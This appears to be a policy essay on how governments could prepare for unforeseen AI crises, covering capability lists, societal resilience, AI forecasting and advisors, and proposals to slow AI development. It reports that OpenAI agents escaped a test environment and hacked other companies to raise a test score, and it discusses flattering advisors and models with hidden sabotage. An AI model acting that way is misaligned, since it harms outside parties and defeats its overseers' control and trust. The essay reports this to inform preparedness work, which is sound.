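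The team suggests that if the ranking holds up with more raters, a government could start preparing before it decides how much risk to accept. However, some of the agreement between rules comes from how the team wrote them. Four of the five require an effectiveness of at least 2, and the order changed under the only rule that requires a 3. The wording of the capabilities matters too. "Institutional mobilisation" is so broad that almost any crisis would probably call for it, whereas "contain compute" describes a particular power.

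Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, far more than biological scenarios did. If a government facing loss of control had all 12, and each worked 90% of the time independently of the others, the whole response would succeed only 28% of the time. Even at 99% each, it would fail about one time in nine. A government that went from six capabilities to seven might be no safer. These odds are probably too pessimistic, since raters who consider one capability at a time may overlook substitutes.

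The team also estimated the gap between what the scenarios required and what governments could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats, where health agencies and cyber defence centres already do much of what is needed. In one concentration of power scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 capabilities was necessary. The team thinks either the list is missing a capability or an emergency response cannot solve the problem.

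### Can published scenarios prepare anyone for an unlisted crisis?

Mengesha and colleagues took all their scenarios from published sources, so none of them can be a true unknown unknown. Adding more axes would not change this, because somebody has to think of each axis. The choice of scenarios also affects the ranking. The team counts every scenario equally to avoid guessing at probabilities, but adding eight scenarios about mass unemployment would move capabilities that help with unemployment up the ranking. A government also cannot use the method to decide how to divide a budget or when to act, or to find out which capabilities it already has.

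One reply is that practising varied scenarios still develops capacities that are useful in other crises. Officials who have practised checking an AI company's claims, or reaching their counterparts abroad at short notice, could do the same in a crisis that resembles none of the scenarios. The pilot gives this some support, because results differed about as much among scenarios of one kind as between kinds. How a crisis unfolds, who controls the technology and whether anyone intends the harm may therefore matter more than whether the crisis involves a virus or a computer network. A crisis that no scenario covers will have these features too.

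But the pilot also contains evidence that capabilities don't transfer easily between threats. Planners who had considered only biological scenarios would have concluded that few capabilities were indispensable. If they had then faced a loss of control over AI, they would have lacked capabilities they had thought unimportant. Coordination probably transfers well, but the powers that end a crisis are more specific to the threat. Researchers could test this by ranking capabilities without considering one kind of threat, then checking how well the ranking suits that threat. Success would only show transfer between listed challenges, but it would be better evidence than anyone has now.

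Planners can also use scenarios to find unexpected interactions. Mengesha notes that AI companies' safety policies deal with each type of hazard separately, so they have no procedure for a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biological laboratory, or for a model that escapes but fails to improve itself. He proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file their planned response to a given scenario. A government might then discover that it expects a cloud company to shut down servers at once, while the company intends to wait for a court order.

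Companies have reasons to resist making specific plans. Everyone benefits from a coordinated response, but each company bears the burden of keeping its own promises, and a vague plan leaves it freer to bargain. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans, for instance with access to publicly funded computers, and making companies post bonds that they would lose if they broke their promises.

### Making society harder to damage

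Officials have limited options once a crisis begins, so some researchers want the rest of society to be ready as well. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early and influential account of this idea. It defines *adaptation* as reducing the expected harm from AI, taking its capabilities and their spread as given, and resilience to advanced AI as the capacity to adapt. Controls on who may develop a model get harder to maintain as more people become able to build one, but hospitals can install better cyber defences whoever has the model. The paper covers accidents, loss of control and gradual social effects as well as deliberate misuse.

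*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators for measuring how well a society could cope with an AI crisis. Pandemic preparedness scores have a mixed record, which is a reason to test any such indicators against real incidents before relying on them.

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience is in a country's own interest. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another too fast for anyone to intervene. Perrow called these *normal accidents*. Jackson argues that adding fast and unpredictable AI agents to power grids and supply chains should make such accidents more common. Countries will therefore benefit from AI only to the extent that its gains exceed the damage, and a country that adopts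 AI late but limits the damage could overtake the leader.

Suppose AI brings each of two countries gains worth 100 a year. The leader loses 90 of that to accidents and misuse, leaving a net gain of 10. The follower starts five years later but has losses 5% lower, at 85.5, leaving a net gain of 14.5. The follower's total gains catch up with the leader's about 16 years after the leader began. If the leader's losses were only 20, the same 5% advantage would take the follower about 400 years to catch up. Jackson's argument is therefore strong only if the damage from AI is nearly as large as its benefits.

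Many of the measures he recommends are simple. People could keep some money in an account that their AI agent cannot reach. A firm could limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so that it can't repeat a mistake thousands of times. Power companies could keep manual controls working, and data centres could install equipment that can shut off one customer's AI system without affecting the others. Many of these measures are useful even against causes nobody has thought of. For example, an operator can switch to manual control without knowing whether a criminal, a foreign state or a faulty agent caused the failure.

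They also cost money every year, and firms facing competition are tempted to drop them. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against the risks. A company that has dismissed the staff who knew how to run its network by hand may not be able to return to running it manually.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They disagree with company leaders who expect a century of progress within a few years and with critics who rely mainly on slowing AI down. They also want to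 reform institutions as well as preserve them. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they would look for faster ways to test drugs safely.

The view that AI will change society over decades makes resilience look more achievable than MacAskill and Moorhouse's view does, because society could learn from small accidents before it meets large ones. Kapoor and colleagues support the slower view with an experiment in which expert reviewers rejected the research papers leading AI agents had produced. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models. If AI soon did open-ended research well, society would have much less time to build resilience than they expect.

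### Several crises at once

A country that can recover from one shock may not be able to recover from many. After most disasters, unharmed regions nearby send ambulances, banks lend, and officials put other work aside. None of this works well if the neighbours have a crisis of their own, as in early 2020, when countries all tried to buy masks at once. Jackson's worst scenario is of this kind, with countries suffering one AI incident after another, many of them caused elsewhere.

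Delays also grow faster than the number of crises. Suppose a national crisis unit handles one emergency at a time and needs an average of four weeks for each. In the simplest standard model of queues, if an emergency arrives every eight weeks on average, each takes an average of eight weeks to resolve, including the wait. If one arrives every five weeks, the average rises to twenty weeks. If they arrive more often than every four weeks, the backlog keeps growing. An exercise with only one crisis would not reveal these delays.

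If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade and problems arrived ten times as often, a government that now copes comfortably would need about ten times the capacity, or a much faster way of working. General capacities would be especially strained because every crisis draws on the same ministers, experts and emergency funds, whereas a cyberattack would not use up a stockpile of masks. Exercises should therefore include two or three unrelated emergencies at once, and governments need trained deputies as well as good leaders.

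### Who would be in charge?

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents depend on somebody in government being able to act on the reports. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

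The UK's AI Security Institute is much better staffed. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to an October statement to Parliament (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Because it competes with AI companies for these specialists, it pays them an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. The institute tests some of the most powerful models before their release, but ministers had to negotiate with the companies and the US government to keep that access. A government whose experts need a company's permission to test its models could lose its best source of information during a dispute with that company.

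Narayan also reported that two pilot projects had used AI to find and address 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments. Repairs like these make attacks harder, whoever the attacker is. Ministers are also considering rules for reporting near misses. Such reports are one of the few ways to learn about an unlisted danger before it does harm, provided staff can report anything that surprised them without having to fit it into a category.

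Preparation for an emergency is less advanced. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident with AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than governments are organised to handle. In October officials were still developing plans for responding to one. In 2026 the UK government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had critics look for flaws in the assessment. This process could include AI, but Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of August, no one was responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

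An AI crisis could easily fall outside any single department's responsibilities. If an AI agent caused hospital computers to fail while it moved money through foreign banks, the health department, the Treasury and the cyber security centre would each be responsible for part of the problem. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, and checking which contacts in companies and allied governments would answer a call. They cite research by Chatham House, a British policy institute, which found that officials were still building these networks of contacts during the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, when they already needed them.

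The UK has responded by moving responsibility for AI closer to the prime minister. In July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced an AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, who was chief scientific adviser during the pandemic. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Zhang, 2026, *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会*). Burnham told MPs that AI research may soon need little or no human involvement, and that people might then struggle to understand or control it. A committee under the prime minister can settle arguments between departments, but it is less suited to running several emergencies at once because the prime minister has so little time.

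Preparations in the United States are more scattered. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed adding AI to the government's procedures for cyber incidents and creating a centre where companies could share warnings. But Jackson finds that the plan ties national advantage mainly to developing and deploying AI quickly, and presents risk management as a source of advantage only when it discusses testing new models. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that the federal list of target capabilities could be extended to AI. FEMA replaced that list in 2011 with a shorter set of core capabilities, so AI planning would now have to start from the newer set. The federal agency that helps defend infrastructure against cyberattacks lost about a third of its staff in the first half of 2025.

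Some responsibility has passed to the states. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to its emergency services office, which has long dealt with fires and earthquakes. New York's AI safety law takes effect in January 2027. Jackson doubts that local officials would know whether they are allowed to cut power to a data centre, or which of its many customers was causing the problem. He wants them to settle both questions with the operators before a crisis.

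If a government names a lead for each kind of crisis on a list, nobody is in charge of the crises that aren't on it. A default rule could cover these by putting one duty officer in charge of any emergency that nobody else has claimed within an hour, until another body formally accepts it. The rule costs almost nothing, and a government can test it without predicting anything, by inventing an incident that fits no category and reporting it by phone at three in the morning.

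## Can AI advisors and reasoning tools help with unforeseen problems?

A duty officer who takes charge of an emergency that fits no category still has to find out what is happening and decide what to do. AI might help with both. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose tools for checking arguments and making forecasts, and these should improve along with the technology that causes the problems. But AI is much better at some of the abilities needed to deal with a surprise than at others.

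### From an odd reading to a decision

Suppose that in 2029 a company starts selling a washing powder with an ingredient that AI designed to clean clothes in cold water. The powder saves electricity and passes the usual safety tests, which last a few days at most. But over several weeks, the ingredient builds up at sewage works and slows the bacteria that remove ammonia, which is poisonous to fish. When the first effects appear, 5% of households use the powder, and that share is doubling every three months.

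Suppose the first sign of an unforeseen problem is a slight rise in ammonia at some of a country's sewage works, too small for the staff at any one of them to worry about. An AI system can notice the rise only if the works measure ammonia and it gets readings from all of them, even if different companies own them. It also has to limit false alarms. If it watches 20,000 measurements, and each has a one in a thousand chance of looking odd by accident in a given week, it will raise about 20 false alarms a week, and officials will soon stop reading them. The system therefore has to look for changes that happen together and rule out ordinary causes before it alerts anyone.

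Then someone has to explain the rise. Cold weather, which slows the same bacteria, or a faulty batch of sensors could produce similar readings. The system has to propose a cause that isn't in any manual and a test to distinguish it from the others, such as comparing towns where the main supermarket stocks the powder with similar towns where it doesn't. It should also report when none of its explanations fits. If a confident wrong answer delayed the government by three months, the number of households using the powder would double in that time.

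If the current trend continues, 40% of households will be using the powder in nine months. It is harder to forecast how badly the powder would harm the rivers, because there is no earlier case to go by. The most useful forecasts are of how many rivers will lose their fish if the government bans the powder now, and how many if it waits for proof.

The government also needs possible responses to compare. It could ban the powder, make the company change the formula, or pump more air into the treatment tanks to help the bacteria. A good AI system would suggest options that water engineers had missed and look for side effects, such as a jump in electricity demand if everyone went back to hot washes in midwinter.

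When an AI system warns that a product is harmful, a minister still has to act on the warning while the manufacturer insists that the evidence is weak. She is more likely to act if the system gives reasons that her own scientists can check, and if she has used it before and knows how often it has been right. Better detection does little good if governments don't act on the evidence, as happened for decades with leaded petrol.

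### Tools that Forethought proposes

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* describes tools for most of these steps, and developers could build many of the tools with existing models. Automated researchers would search public data for information that only insiders now know. Forethought would keep them away from subjects such as military weaknesses, where publishing the findings could make conflict more likely. A public forecasting platform would estimate probabilities for important questions as well as a superforecaster does, and a scenario tool would describe the likely results of different actions.

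*Reliability tracking* would help people decide whom to believe. A system would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score them against what happened. In the washing powder case, the minister could see how often the manufacturer's earlier assurances had proved true. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from incentives, because people who know their record is public will be more careful about what they say. It suggests starting with well-known pundits, and perhaps funding the work by selling assessments of companies' statements to financial firms. But a good score could mislead when a problem is truly new, because a company that has always been right about ordinary detergents may know nothing about this one.

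Negotiation aids would look for agreements that everyone could accept, which is most useful when a dispute covers too many issues for people to work through every possible compromise. Related tools would let people prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. The manufacturer might refuse to give the regulator its formula in case competitors got hold of it. An AI system that both sides trusted could examine the formula, report only whether it contained anything likely to slow the bacteria, and then forget the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers can make an AI negotiator forget what it has learned, which no human go-between could promise to do.

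The most ambitious proposal is AI for *macrostrategy*, the study of very broad questions about how to handle the arrival of advanced AI. Such a system might design institutions for digital minds, look for risks in emerging technologies, or make conceptual discoveries that change what counts as a problem. Forethought thinks that preparation could bring it forward by about three to six months, and that even this could matter enormously. Preparation would include collecting examples of good strategic reasoning for training, writing tests, and building *scaffolds*, software that gives a model tools and divides its work into steps. It would also include training human managers, reserving computing power, and being ready to spend far more than $100 million on running the models.

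Forethought gives no calculation for the figure of three to six months. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, six months would contain about five years of change at the ordinary pace, so the claim is plausible. But getting good advice sooner helps only with decisions that would otherwise be made before it was available. If ten irreversible decisions were spread randomly over five years, advice that arrived six months sooner would be in time for one more of them, on average.

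Forethought expects AI's strategic judgement to keep lagging behind its other skills unless there is a special effort to improve it. Strategic questions rarely have an agreed right answer to train on, and the people who usually rate AI answers may be poor strategists. Training text also contains few examples of excellent strategic thinking. Researchers have compiled one set of arguments rated by thoughtful people, but Forethought thinks training would need dozens of times as many ratings.

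### AI against the best human forecasters

The best evidence is about forecasting. In the summer 2026 round of FutureEval, a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, which means the AI team gave roughly 18% less probability to what actually happened than the professionals did. By spring 2026, the lead had fallen to 1.25 points.

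Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more AI systems to the team made it worse. Wilson found that a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12 points.

Specialised scaffolds account for some of the progress in AI forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026 off-the-shelf models were approaching the combined forecast of everyone on Metaculus but were still far behind professional forecasters. That comparison left out systems built for forecasting. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that these systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup by late August. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political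 questions. He has since changed his mind, though he also works with an AI forecasting company. Alexander (2026) thinks general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, as he writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

A more disputed result comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions are about how a published statistic will change, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions.

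The superforecasters in that comparison made their predictions in 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the AI systems are being compared with people who last took part two years ago. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for the gap with a statistical extrapolation, which it admits becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

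Another weakness of the market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which they can copy. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the site by 11 August had done worse than that price. None had clearly done better, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The Forecasting Research Institute values these questions because they often call for judgement about one-off events. But if a forecaster can do so well by copying the price, the people trading in the market have already done much of the judging. There is no market for a problem that nobody has noticed, so the first forecasts about the washing powder would have no price to copy.

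Governments need conditional forecasts more than ordinary ones. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts at the institute think AI is still behind the top superforecasters and expect it to improve gradually.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Regions where fish are already dying are the most likely to ban the powder, so a forecaster who learns of a ban may correctly predict more dead fish, although the ban didn't kill them. To test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision, the institute's researchers use Freeciv, a free strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play on from there many times to see what difference it makes.

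AI progress is unusually hard for both people and AI systems to forecast. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but it did. A government that relied on such forecasts to decide when to start preparing would probably have started too late.

### Judgement without an answer key

Forecasting questions eventually get answers, which developers can use to improve their systems, but nobody finds out for certain whether a government chose the best response to a surprise. In the closest tests of this kind of judgment, AI systems judge or propose research, since the value of a research idea is also unclear at the start.

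In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a model write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. From these scores, Baig and colleagues picked 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher judged one clearly better. They estimate that another researcher would agree with that judgment about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while chance is 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even the best model may have been guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

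The models seem to struggle mainly when comparing answers to the same question, which is what a minister would do when choosing between several responses to one problem. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which suggests that it chose wrongly on most of the pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how closely each proposal answers the question.

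People find such judgements hard too. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they talked to each other, and 68% of the time afterwards, counting only the scores they felt sure of. A government could copy that procedure cheaply, with or without AI.

Proposing ideas is a separate skill from judging them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six AI models access only to research up to 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often found the right topics and methods but rarely the specific approaches researchers went on to use. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI marked the AI proposals down most on their chance of success, and those that resembled no human paper did worst. This is discouraging for unforeseen problems, which may need unusual answers, although experts may undervalue unfamiliar ideas.

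AI has done far better on ARC-AGI-3, another test of novelty. Its games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out, according to R&D World, but GPT-6 Astra later reached 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. It needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed. The test's designers had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

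These games are unfamiliar, but they respond to every move, and it is clear when the player has won. AI may therefore struggle more with problems that lack a clear answer than with unfamiliar ones. In the washing powder case, AI would probably be good at working out why ammonia had risen, because it could test each explanation against the readings, but there is much less reason to trust it to choose the response. A conceptual discovery, such as a new argument about which beings can suffer, would be harder still, because experiments might never settle it.

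An advisor must also recognise when it doesn't know something, and models differ widely in how often they guess instead of admitting it. Frequent guessing does limited harm on familiar subjects, where a model knows most of the answers. Suppose a model guesses wrongly on 60% of the questions it can't answer and admits ignorance on the rest. If it knows 90% of the answers, it is wrong 6% of the time, but if it knows only 20%, it is wrong 48% of the time. A government facing an unforeseen problem might therefore reasonably prefer a less knowledgeable model that guesses less.

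### Does AI advice improve people's decisions?

Even a good AI advisor is useful only if people make better decisions after listening to it. The controlled studies are encouraging but mostly involve GPT-4, a model from 2023. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,200 Americans talked with GPT-4 about either a conspiracy theory they believed or an unrelated subject. The first group's confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite follow-up work suggesting that the model persuaded people mainly through the facts it supplied. That is a good sign for subjects with plenty of established facts, but few facts are established when an unforeseen problem first appears.

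In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Those with a strong assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that offered no predictions. However, one of the strong assistants was designed to give overconfident advice, and its users were also more accurate, so it is unclear how much the quality of the advice mattered.

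In the most relevant experiment on open-ended problems, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). They found no clear effect on average, but owners who had been doing well did about 15% better with the mentor, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. If the same is true of governments, AI advisors would help competent ministries most and could make weak ones worse, which would increase the need for capable officials.

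### Why officials might go without

Purchasing and data privacy rules may prevent some officials from using the best AI when they need it. Others will have access but ignore the AI's advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that politicians could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for loyalty, shared ideology or personal acquaintance. People who know that AI can argue well for anything might also start to distrust even its sound arguments.

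Early work could remove some of these obstacles. Developers could show that a system is secure enough for sensitive work. Governments could train staff on current models and, before a crisis, agree on terms for future ones. Forethought also suggests asking decision-makers to commit informally to taking AI research on strategy into account.

Trust in AI advisors will probably depend most on a visible track record. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts by AI systems from three companies, with the systems' reasoning, alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. A ministry could make a similar comparison privately by putting its everyday questions to its own advisers and to an AI system, then checking the answers a year later. It would then know before an emergency which subjects the system handles badly.

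### Flattery, shared errors and power

An AI advisor may tell a minister what she wants to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, but they rated those answers higher. These experiments suggest that users may not notice the difference between flattery and honesty, which would weaken MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that competition will favour honest models because users will prefer them.

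Outside checks look more promising. Forethought is most enthusiastic about an independent organisation that would test models for traits such as intellectual honesty and compare their behaviour with the standards their developers publish. The minister could also ask for the best case against each option before she reveals her preference.

Governments that consult the same few models may all make the same mistake. If three independent advisers are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong only about 10% of the time, but if they always err together, the figure stays at 20%. Using models from different companies reduces this risk less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The problem extends to matters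 of judgement. When Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked models to choose the next step for a research project, models that disagreed with the human authors sometimes agreed with one another, and they often leaned towards scaling up or generalising the existing work. Human specialists with unusual views may therefore be more valuable to governments that use AI than to other governments.

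Good advice also makes its user more powerful. A leader who wanted to escape legal limits could use AI to find loopholes, turn opponents against each other and test thousands of plans, especially if only a few people had access to the best models. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose giving many people access, while withholding dangerous knowledge such as how to design bioweapons. They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. In an emergency, it would be hard to tell which requests to refuse. A request for help in bypassing parliament to ban a washing powder within a day could come from a responsible minister or from one testing a new power. Publishing forecasts and reliability scores is less likely to help one leader gain power, because the opposition and the press can use them too.

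An AI advisor might depend on the same technology that is causing the crisis. A cyberattack on data centres could cut officials off from the advisor, and a hidden flaw in a widely used model could both contribute to the crisis and distort the advice. AI that spreads persuasive falsehoods might also arrive before AI that can reliably expose them. Forethought wants independent experts to examine models for sabotage and secret loyalties, but this would help only with faults the experts knew how to look for. Giving up AI advice altogether would put officials at a disadvantage if events were moving much faster than they could think. A less drastic precaution is to keep an older, well-tested model on the government's own computers and to hold some exercises with every AI system switched off.

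## What is gained by buying time and keeping decisions reversible?

An official who must work without AI advice needs longer to think. Governments could give her more time by slowing AI development, or limit the harm from her mistakes by keeping decisions reversible. Both are general preparation, since neither requires knowing what will go wrong.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described why governments often miss the right moment to act, a problem now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Collingridge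 advised choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma.

Faster progress makes the dilemma worse. Suppose 1% of firms let AI agents set their prices, the share doubles every year, and a harmful side effect takes three years to appear. By then 8% of firms use the agents, and if a law takes two more years to pass, the share reaches 32%. If everything except law-making happens ten times as fast, the side effect appears in less than four months, again when 8% of firms use the agents. But the law still takes two years, and when it passes, every firm has depended on the agents for more than a year and a half.

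Programming has changed about this fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the major AI companies.

### The campaign to slow AI down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagreed about the danger could sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, thought the signatories played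 down the risk of extinction. He also doubted that security measures could contain machines that improve themselves. If he is right, extra time is useful mainly for deciding not to build them.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had unexpectedly escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training.

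Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for a general slowdown. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act as agents or deceive much, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger models. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, delay now has option value, because what researchers learn in the meantime can inform later decisions.

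On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside each company. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, though it may lengthen this over time (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

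A wait of fixed length has the most effect when progress is fastest. Suppose the first of five models takes eight months to build, and each model doubles the speed of research once its developer is allowed to use it. During a wait, the developer keeps working with older models.

| Months to build | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second model | 4 | 4.25 | 5.5 |
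| Third model | 2 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| Fourth model | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Fifth model | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| All five | 15.5 | 16.5 | 20.5 |

The 90-day wait makes the second model take more than a third longer and the fifth take three times as long. The 14-day wait adds only a month to the whole series. Progress still accelerates under either rule, because every model eventually contributes to the research.

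### What could anyone discover in 90 days?

Investigators could learn a good deal about the model. Ninety days would be long enough for METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, or for the month or so that researchers spent checking Claude's attack on weakened AES, but 14 days would be too short for either. METR published its investigation of OpenAI's escaped agents about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident. Investigators often notice things they were not looking for.

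Harms that depend on how people use a model would take longer to appear, and political responses take longer still. VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House but Congress had passed no new law. The wait he proposes is about that long, so it would be most useful against a danger that a company can correct by itself, such as a flaw in training, and much less useful against one that requires a treaty.

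In *Cyber attacks?*, Blanchette and Vaast would use a slowdown to practise *anticipatory thinking*, which means routinely imagining unlikely but very damaging failures as part of testing and governance. Like any more careful list of possible failures, this would catch some overlooked side effects but anticipate few conceptual discoveries.

A different proposal, from Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, would set shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and have companies prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. But a company can prove its safeguards only against dangers that somebody has described, so the scheme would help against other dangers only by slowing companies down.

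### Starting sooner in order to go more slowly

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to slow the fastest phase of an intelligence explosion. A leading country could build a large lead and use part of it to proceed more cautiously. Governments could require measures that are worth having anyway, such as safety tests before release, which would also slow development. A less obvious option is to start the explosion earlier.

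This could work if software has limited room to improve. If AI software could still become 10,000 times as efficient, for example, AI that takes over research before anyone has made those gains might make them all quickly. But if people had already made a hundredfold gain, only another hundredfold would remain, and after that progress would depend on building more chips and data centres. Starting earlier would also mean the world has fewer chips, so fewer AI researchers could run at once. Many unforeseen problems will probably appear only after the explosion begins. A slower explosion would give people more time to notice each one, and good AI advice might arrive before the worst of them.

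The benefit of starting the explosion early depends on how much longer it then lasts. If it would otherwise last all of 2030, and an early start spread it over 2028, 2029 and 2030, people would have three years to respond instead of one, and the explosion would end no sooner. If the early explosion lasted only through 2028 and 2029, they would have two years to respond, but the most dangerous technologies would arrive a year sooner. In both cases they would lose two quiet years in which to build institutions. If each new algorithm opened the way to others, early research would not use up the supply of algorithms left to find, and the whole explosion would come sooner.

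Nobody knows how much further software can improve, so this is a gamble. Unlike a slowdown, which a government can end if it regrets it, this can't be reversed, because an algorithm can't be undiscovered. The chance to start early may also have passed. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors.

### Triggers, expiry dates and stages

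Agreeing in advance on a trigger for a pause saves time people would otherwise spend arguing about whether to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such an agreement has little downside if the condition never arises. Developers could tie a trigger to a specific danger, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons. A trigger tied to the speed of progress would be more general, because fast progress makes every kind of surprise harder to handle.

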